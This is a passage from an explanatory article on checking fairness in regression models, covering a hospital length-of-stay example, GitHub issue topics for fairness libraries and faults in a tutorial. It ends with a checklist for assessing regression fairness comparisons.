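The study doesn't report how many projects predicted a number, but one of its examples predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. The project then checks for bias by race and gender using true and false positive rates, which require a cut-off to turn length of stay into a yes or no. The check appears under the heading "patient selection", so a cut-off may well have been the right choice. But the check would not detect a model that underestimates long stays for one group while still putting those patients on the correct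 side of the cut-off.

Das and colleagues also sorted 4,212 issue reports and comments from the libraries' GitHub pages by topic. The largest topics were using datasets (33%), asking for opinions (20%) and choosing or preparing features (12%). Users had trouble installing the libraries, deciding what fairness meant in their case, and checking whether mitigation had worked. The percentages don't reflect only users' problems, because the libraries' own developers also posted in these discussions.

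These difficulties are likely to be worse for regression. The Holistic AI tutorial is one of the few complete examples a beginner can copy, and it has three faults that produce no error message: an unreachable loss limit, a mislabelled metric, and a feature that nearly duplicates the sensitive attribute.

### A checklist for someone else's regression comparison

- **Criterion:** The researchers state which criterion each method enforces, and rank methods only against others with the same target.
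- **Meaning of the number:** Readers can tell whether a high prediction helps or harms the person, and what produced the recorded outcomes.
- **Units:** All errors and gaps are in the same units, next to the error of predicting the average for everyone.
- **Features:** The model has no near-copies of the sensitive attribute, or the researchers explain why they kept them.
- **Access to the group:** The comparison separates methods that need a new person's group from those that don't.
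- **Loss settings:** For bounded group loss, the limit is achievable and the range covers every plausible prediction.
- **Errors by group:** The results give each group's error before and after mitigation, not just a ratio or a difference.
- **Noise:** The researchers used several splits and report the size of the smallest test group and the gap that chance alone would produce.
- **Partial correction:** Post-processing could leave a gap if other methods could, and the researchers fitted it on data that the model hadn't trained on.
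- **Cut-offs:** If the researchers turned the number into a yes or no, someone actually uses that cut-off.
- **Software:** The paper gives the library, version, class and settings, and at least one printed metric matches a calculation by hand.
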